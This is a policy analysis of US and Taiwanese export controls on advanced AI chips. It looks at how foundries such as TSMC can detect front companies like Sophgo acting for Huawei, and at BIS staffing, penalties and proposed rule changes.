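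A foundry can apply the new test with much more certainty. Sophgo could have understated the speed of its die, called it a car chip or promised to leave out the HBM, and TSMC would have had trouble disproving any of this. Under the November rule, TSMC would have needed a licence to make a 7 nm die for Sophgo whatever Sophgo claimed, because it knew that Sophgo was Chinese. The rule also stops a Chinese designer from ordering a small, efficient AI chip that is truly within the transistor limit, or a set of such chips to use together.

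A foundry can be certain about the chip but not about the customer. To deceive it, a company now has to lie about its own ownership or about who will get the chips, and those facts are harder to verify than a transistor count.

### Phones, televisions and cars

Phone processors cannot realistically move to an older process. Xiaomi's XRING O1 has 19 billion transistors on a 3 nm process. Even at the highest density of TSMC's 16 nm process, it would need about 655 square millimetres, nearly the size of the Ascend 910B's die, and at 28 nm it would be even larger. No published report identifies Xiaomi as a customer whose deliveries stopped, but a company headquartered in China needs a licence for a chip like this.

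Chinese phone makers can still buy processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Both are approved designers, so TSMC can accept their own statements about their phone chips, make the chips and ship them to China. The rule threatens China's phone-chip designers much more than its phone makers, and Qualcomm and MediaTek could benefit. This weakens the security argument for the rule, since a Chinese phone will contain a comparable 3 nm processor whether or not a Chinese company designs it.

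Television and car chips can be moved to an older process more easily, because many of them do not need the latest one. A designer could redraw a 16 nm television chip for 28 nm, but the chip would be larger and use more power, and the designer would have to pay for new masks and wait for the first wafers. Carmakers also test chips for a long time before accepting them. Some driver-assistance processors, which analyse pictures from several cameras at once, would probably not fit on a 28 nm die.

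BIS could reduce these costs without giving up much security by adopting the Semiconductor Industry Association's proposed exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. At the A100's ratio of computing power to transistors, such a chip would have a TPP of at most about 920, below every threshold in 3A090. At the H100's ratio, it could reach nearly 2,000, enough to fall under 3A090.a, so BIS should also adopt the association's optional condition that the chip has no HBM or fast connections between dies. Most television chips and many car chips would then be exempt, while the larger 7 nm dies that Chinese AI companies want would still need a licence. The exemption would not cover Xiaomi's processor, which has 19 billion transistors. To allow chips like that, BIS would have to go back to accepting a transistor count from the foundry or packaging company, or grant licences readily.

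### Whether China's own chipmakers gain

Caixin expects the rule to benefit Chinese makers of AI chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment and to hurt developers of AI models. This fits the long-standing objection that export controls create a protected market for Chinese suppliers. If a chip designer in Shanghai cannot order from TSMC, its most obvious alternative is SMIC, and each order gives SMIC more experience and money for equipment.

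SMIC's limited capacity weakens this argument for the near future. Suppose a Chinese company moves an order for 10 million phone processors, each 100 square millimetres, to SMIC's 7 nm line. About 640 fit on a wafer, so the order takes at least 15,600 wafers, more than three quarters of the monthly 7 nm output that CSIS reported in March 2025. At the yield CSIS gave for the Ascend 910B, the same wafers could have provided about 250,000 fully working AI dies. SMIC has expanded since March 2025, but phone and AI chips still compete for the same machines. BIS may therefore slow China's production of AI processors for a while by sending phone designers back to SMIC.

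The objection is stronger for 16 nm chips. SMIC has made chips at 14 nm since 2019, so it can replace TSMC for many television and car chips without using its scarce 7 nm capacity. These orders give SMIC steady revenue, and the United States gains no security from the move. Even if BIS later relaxes the rule, designers who have redesigned their chips for SMIC will have little reason to return to a foundry that stopped deliveries with three days' notice.

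The rule does the most good and the least harm when it stops AI processors at 7 nm and below, because SMIC cannot yet make enough of them. At 16 nm, it mostly moves business to China.

The Chinese government warned the United States of retaliation, The Straits Times reported. Donald Trump was in Shenzhen that week to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, which made the timing delicate. Chinese pressure has worked before, when BIS suspended its 2025 rule on affiliates of listed companies as part of a trade truce. BIS could suspend the closure of the packaging routes too.

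Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Foundries and designers will probably ask for relief for small chips and for more time to finish wafers already in production. BIS does not have to change anything in response.

### Unvetted designers in other countries

The rule settles the licence question for a company like PowerAIR, as long as the company stays in Singapore. The invented Singapore designer, for example, wants TSMC to send bare AI dies to an unapproved packaging plant in Malaysia. TSMC has to presume that the dies belong in 3A090.a, and only an approved designer can show otherwise. Such chips now need a licence for Malaysia, so TSMC has to apply for one or turn the order down, whether or not BIS is enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

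If the same people set up their company in Manila and choose a packaging plant in the Philippines, TSMC still has to presume that the dies are AI chips. But BIS has rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, and the Philippines is not among the restricted destinations, so TSMC can ship the dies without a licence, a transistor count or a report to BIS unless it knows or has reason to know that they are for a Chinese company.

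BIS has therefore ended the uncertainty that had existed since May 2025, but for much of the world it chose the lenient reading. Representative Moolenaar had suggested that BIS repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries. BIS repealed the rule but kept a requirement based on a list of countries instead of creating a worldwide one, and a front company can choose a country that is not on the list.

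If that happens, the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, which should be faster than writing a new rule. BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Singapore seems to have taken the threat seriously. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could facilitate US checks on the use of AI chips and would not allow anyone to circumvent the controls, according to The Straits Times.

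Both responses depend on BIS discovering the diversion, and moving a shell company takes less time than adding a country to the list. A front company in Taiwan or Japan might not need to move, because it could qualify as an authorized designer if it hid its Chinese owner. TSMC's decision to examine intermediaries in those places too is sensible, because the list of countries does not cover that risk.

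## Evidence that does not come from the customer

TSMC now asks its customers more about their owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, but a front company can prepare documents to answer all of these questions. A foundry needs evidence from someone other than the customer to catch a front company. The table lists the main kinds of such evidence and applies each to the dies TSMC made for Sophgo in 2023 and 2024.

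| Evidence | Who holds it | When it first helps | Could it have exposed Sophgo before the first delivery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teardowns | Specialist laboratories | Once the finished product is on sale | No, but an earlier one could have stopped later deliveries |
| Ownership and payment records | Company registers, investors, banks | Before the order | Probably not, though they could have raised doubts |
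| Licences for design software and circuit blocks | The suppliers | While engineers are designing the chip | Possibly |
| Counts of dies after delivery | The foundry and the packaging company | A few months after the first delivery | No, but they could have limited the loss |
| Intelligence and informants | Governments, insiders | At any time | Only if someone knew and told TSMC |
| Visits by officials | BIS and partner governments | Before delivery, if there is a licence application | Unlikely, because Sophgo's order did not lead to one |

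### Taking products apart

TechInsights exposed the Sophgo orders by finding a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. A teardown is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. The laboratory photographs the silicon, and details of the manufacturing process show which foundry made it. But the silicon doesn't show who placed the order, and only TSMC could match the die to a customer.

A teardown cannot stop the first deliveries, because a laboratory has to wait until it can buy the product, but it could stop later ones. TSMC made at least 90,000 of these dies a month on average, so a teardown six months earlier could have kept more than half a million of them from Huawei. The US government could get earlier teardowns by buying each new Chinese AI processor and having it opened immediately. A teardown could also test SemiAnalysis's claim that TSMC still makes network switches and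 a data-centre processor for Huawei.

The products are harder to obtain than to take apart. Huawei sells its AI processors mainly inside China. In October 2025 the Chinese government also put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity list" and barred Chinese organisations and individuals from giving it information.

### Owners and payments

A foundry can check company registers before it accepts an order. In PowerAIR's case, the register and a web search would have been enough to make a foundry hesitate. Sophgo's public ties were to Bitmain, not Huawei. In March 2021 prosecutors in New Taipei accused Bitmain of recruiting Taiwanese chip engineers through two local companies that hid their Chinese ownership. The case had nothing to do with Huawei, and Bitmain had long bought mining chips from TSMC in large quantities. Still, the link to Bitmain gave TSMC and the Taiwanese authorities some reason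 to ask questions when Sophgo ordered hundreds of thousands of AI dies.

Payment records might have revealed more. If the wafers cost about $500 million, as estimated, Sophgo had to get that money from somewhere. TSMC could have asked for audited accounts and contracts with the companies buying the finished chips. If a designer cannot pay for an order from its own revenue or its investors' money, somebody else is probably paying. Sophgo's accounts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have failed this test.

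Banks can see payments. Since November 2023, BIS and the US Treasury have asked them to mark reports of suspected export-control evasion with a key term. But American banks would at most have seen Sophgo paying TSMC in dollars, which looks like an ordinary purchase. Huawei could have paid Sophgo in yuan through Chinese banks, which have no reason to report the payments to the US government.

### Design software and licensed circuit blocks

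Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of the software for designing advanced chips. They know how many licences a customer has bought and often which process node it is working on. A company with only a few licences is unlikely to have designed a large AI processor. BIS's vetting form has no question about where a design came from, which the software suppliers could help to establish.

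Designers also license ready-made circuit blocks, such as processor cores or the interface to HBM. A supplier can put an identifying tag in the block's layout that a foundry's software can read, usually to calculate royalties. If a customer submits a die with an HBM interface but has never licensed one, either its own engineers drew the interface or another company did.

TSMC could have asked Sophgo to let its suppliers confirm what it had bought. This might have shown that Sophgo lacked tools needed for the design it submitted, but Sophgo designed AI chips and probably had much of the necessary software. Sophgo could also have claimed that it designed the interface itself. No rule requires software suppliers to disclose what they know, and their contracts usually treat it as confidential.

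The suppliers also have the same commercial reasons as a foundry not to examine customers closely. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay a $95 million penalty to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year describes the offence as exporting design software and hardware to Chinese parties on the Entity List whose work was critical to modernising China's nuclear weapons. According to the Justice Department, employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that one customer was an alias for a listed military university, and hid this from the company's compliance staff. Cadence therefore had direct evidence that the customer was a front, but the employees who had that evidence were selling to the customer.

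### Counting dies after delivery

A foundry knows how many dies it has shipped, and the packaging company knows how many it received, spoiled and finished, so the two can compare figures to see whether any are missing. The foundry could also withhold each quarter's wafers until the packaging company has accounted for the previous quarter's. At Sophgo's average rate, Huawei might then have received about 270,000 dies in the first quarter before deliveries stopped, instead of two million or more. These checks work only if the packaging company is honest and someone confirms that the finished chips went to the customers Sophgo had named.

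Most proposals for tracing chips concern finished processors. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include location verification. That could help find a smuggled Nvidia processor, because Nvidia designs the chip and can build in the feature. It would do little against a front company, because the hidden buyer controls the design and can leave the feature out or make it report a false location.

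### Intelligence and informants

US agencies may learn of a front company from intercepted messages or from another government. BIS can use such information without publishing it. Its July 2024 guidance describes several kinds of confidential letter, including "red flag" letters that warn a company about a customer and "is informed" letters that impose a licence requirement. A letter about Sophgo in 2023 would have solved TSMC's problem, but there is no public evidence that any US agency suspected Sophgo before the teardown.

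Information also moves slowly inside the government. BIS writes reports on how reliable foreign companies are and keeps them on a classified website. The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) found that few staff at the Defense and Energy departments could open this site, although both departments review licence applications. Energy officials said they did not always know a report existed. If officials with security clearances have this much trouble, a compliance officer in Taiwan will rarely benefit from the reports.

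The Entity List is the public way to warn foundries, and BIS has almost stopped adding to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Lutnick and Kessler on 29 July 2026 that BIS had made no additions since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also cited reports that BIS had declined to list more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. If those reports are accurate, a foundry can check a customer against the list and find nothing even though US officials have already flagged that customer. The reports do not establish how many of these companies order chips.

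An insider could have exposed Sophgo before TSMC made any wafers, because engineers at Huawei or Sophgo must have known whose design it was. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants a share of the fines that result from their tips. The reward might persuade an employee of a front company in Singapore or Taiwan to come forward, but an engineer in China would be taking a much greater risk.

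### Visits by officials

BIS can send an export control officer to a foreign company before it decides on a licence or after the goods have arrived. An officer who visited Sophgo before the order would have found a real chip designer with engineers and products. A visit a year later would have been more useful, because the officer could have asked what had happened to the dies, and Sophgo would have had great difficulty showing the officer either hundreds of thousands of dies or the customers who had bought them.

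Such a visit was unlikely. TSMC had not applied for a licence, so BIS did not learn of the order from an application. BIS picks companies to visit partly from US shipping records, which do not include wafers sent from Taiwan to China. Officers also need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a company in China.

BIS does few of these checks even for goods shipped from the United States. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS approved 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong in the five fiscal years to September 2024, or about one for every 14,600 of the more than 9.3 million shipments exporters made there. The auditors found 99 of the 642 checks still open, including 23 that BIS had never carried out. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists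 had not submitted the results for approval on time, and half of these cases had stayed open for more than a year. In 13 of the 76, BIS had not put a Chinese party with an unsatisfactory result on its watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the agency's computer system could not alert them to overdue checks.

Kessler replied on 8 May 2026. He accepted both of the auditors' recommendations to supervise the checks more closely, but disputed their conclusion that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls on China. He argued that the checks were only one part of enforcement and that the administration was fixing weaknesses it had inherited. President Biden was in office for most of the 60-month period, but nearly 16 months fell under President Trump's first administration. The auditors were also still working in February 2026, more than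 a year after Biden left office, and BIS corrected some of the failures only because of the audit.

Officials can also be deceived on site. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers to China through intermediaries in South-East Asia. Prosecutors allege that the group set up non-working replicas in a warehouse to mislead inspectors. A team of chip engineers would be harder to fake than a row of servers, but a front company could still borrow an office and staff for a day.

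### BIS's staff and delays

In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, or roughly 560 for every pre-shipment check. The scarcity of these checks has mattered more since November 2026, because many Chinese designers' chips now need a licence. A licence application lets BIS examine a customer before delivery, but in most cases it will do so from Washington, without visiting the customer.

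BIS has few officers abroad. In June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that he wanted to increase their number from 12 to 30 (Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). By the time of the 2027 budget request, the planned increase was from 25 to more than 65 (Mondaq's *More guards no guides*). These officers carried out about 88 per cent of the checks in the 2025 fiscal year. If there were about a dozen of them for most of that year, each did around 135 checks, or two to three a week, often in several countries.

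Staffing for licence processing has not kept up with the workload either. GAO counted 585 funded positions at BIS in the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of them vacant. The part of BIS that processes licences had 218 positions, one more than in 2013, although it processed 53 per cent more applications in 2023 than in 2013. Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

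Warren wrote in her July letter that the Commerce Department had lost about 20 per cent of its staff, and asked how many people had left its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). She also complained that the average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS had already given the 2025 figure in its annual report, but compared it with 60 days in 2024 and a legal benchmark of 90. It added that a 43-day government shutdown had slowed its work.

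Both comparisons are correct, and together they show that most of the slowdown happened before the current administration took office. But the average covers only applications that BIS has processed. Warren cited reports that BIS was holding others indefinitely, and those would not count until it decided them. Even 62 days is a long time for a designer with wafers waiting at TSMC, and an order of this kind will probably take longer than a routine one.

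BIS has asked Congress for a much larger budget of $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including 290 more agents, 57 people to find leads and prepare cases, and 38 engineers (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). The engineers could be the most useful for foundry orders, because part of their job would be to help decide whether a product needs a licence. Most of the agents would investigate violations inside the United States, far from where a front company orders wafers.

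Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. They may, but fine revenue is a poor basis for deciding where to send staff, because BIS can fine a company after it has shipped the chips but collects nothing from a check that stops the shipment.

### What Taiwan can do

Taiwan has powers over TSMC that Washington lacks. Its customs officers see the wafers leave, and its prosecutors can search offices and question staff. But while TSMC was making dies for Sophgo, Taiwan's export blacklist did not include Huawei. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, the foundry Huawei uses, in June 2025, six years after the United States listed Huawei. Taiwanese companies now need government permission to do business with either company.

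Such a list cannot stop a front company with a different name, and it also has gaps. In August 2026 a Taiwan-based researcher recommended that the government review companies the United States had listed before 2022, rather than copy every American decision (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026)).

Taiwan could not prosecute people simply for sending AI chips to China without permission, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Taipei Times in June. Prosecutors therefore accused the first suspected chip smugglers they detained, in May 2026, of falsifying documents. The authorities suspected that the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

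The June report described a plan to restrict sales of AI chips to all customers in China, probably above a threshold of computing power like the American one. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin confirmed in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its control list, but he gave no starting date (Liberty Times, 2026). Offenders would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both (Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*). The fine is trivial for a foundry, but the threat of prison could deter a sales manager.

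Kung linked the measures to commitments Taiwan had made in its trade agreement with the United States. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the economy ministry also plans to align its rules with the US foreign direct product rule. Taiwan doesn't need that rule to control goods made on its own territory, so alignment probably means covering the same chips and destinations.

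A control based on computing power would have left TSMC with the same problem it had under US rules in 2023, because Sophgo could have given the Taiwanese government the same false figures. Taiwan would do better to copy the American presumption as well, but none of the reports mentions a plan to do so. Taiwan would also have to decide whether to require permits for countries such as the Philippines, where a front company can still order without a US licence. Requiring them could close part of the gap that BIS left in November.

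A ban on AI chip sales to all Chinese customers would probably provoke a stronger reaction from China than the 2025 blacklisting, after which China's foreign ministry accused Taiwan's governing party of "kneeling" to the United States. Taiwanese leaders have also been uneasy about restricting their most important industry. In 2025 they imposed curbs on chip exports to South Africa and withdrew them two days later.

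### Foundries, governments and penalties

TSMC has argued that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final user, and there is a good case for having governments do more of the vetting. They can use intelligence, demand bank records and inspect a company in another country. They also see orders placed with several foundries at once. An applicant can appeal if BIS refuses a licence, but a small designer that TSMC wrongly suspects and turns away has few alternatives.

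However, a government can vet only the customers it knows about, and BIS has too few people to do it. The foundry is involved from the beginning. It has the layout and its archive of earlier designs, and it can refuse to proceed until the customer answers its questions. But it has little reason to use this information or leverage if it bears no risk.

The size of the penalty matters because the chipmaker profits from the sale. TSMC's gross margin in 2023 and 2024 was about 55 per cent, so wafers worth $500 million would have earned it roughly $275 million before overheads and tax.

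- At the rate of Seagate's settlement, the fine would be about $136 million. The order would still be profitable even if the government were certain to discover it.
- At the legal maximum of twice the value, the fine would be $1 billion. The expected fine would exceed the profit if the chance of discovery were above 27.5 per cent.

This comparison leaves out the damage to TSMC's relations with Washington, which probably matters more to the company than either sum. But it shows why small settlements give a foundry little reason to investigate its customers more closely. BIS seems to have understood this. It describes Applied Materials' $252 million penalty as the legal maximum for that case, so a foundry can no longer assume that it will get a discount like Seagate's.

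Heavier fines improve a chipmaker's checks only when there is evidence it can find. TSMC can compare layouts, ask how a customer is paying and count dies. It cannot discover a private agreement between Huawei and a designer that looks honest, however large the fine. If the fine is high enough, TSMC will turn away every unfamiliar customer, including honest start-ups.

Companies are also getting less help understanding what BIS expects. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, makes a similar point about the Commerce Department's contact with industry. This combination is especially bad for foundries because BIS has changed their rules several times and left important questions unanswered for months.

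Holding foundries and BIS each responsible for the evidence they can reach would be fairer. A foundry should face heavy penalties if it ignores a match in its own archive or an order far beyond its customer's means. BIS should have to warn foundries about companies it already suspects, and answer quickly when they report a doubtful design. For a large AI die from an unfamiliar customer, the foundry could ship a small first batch and wait for BIS's answer before it sends the rest.
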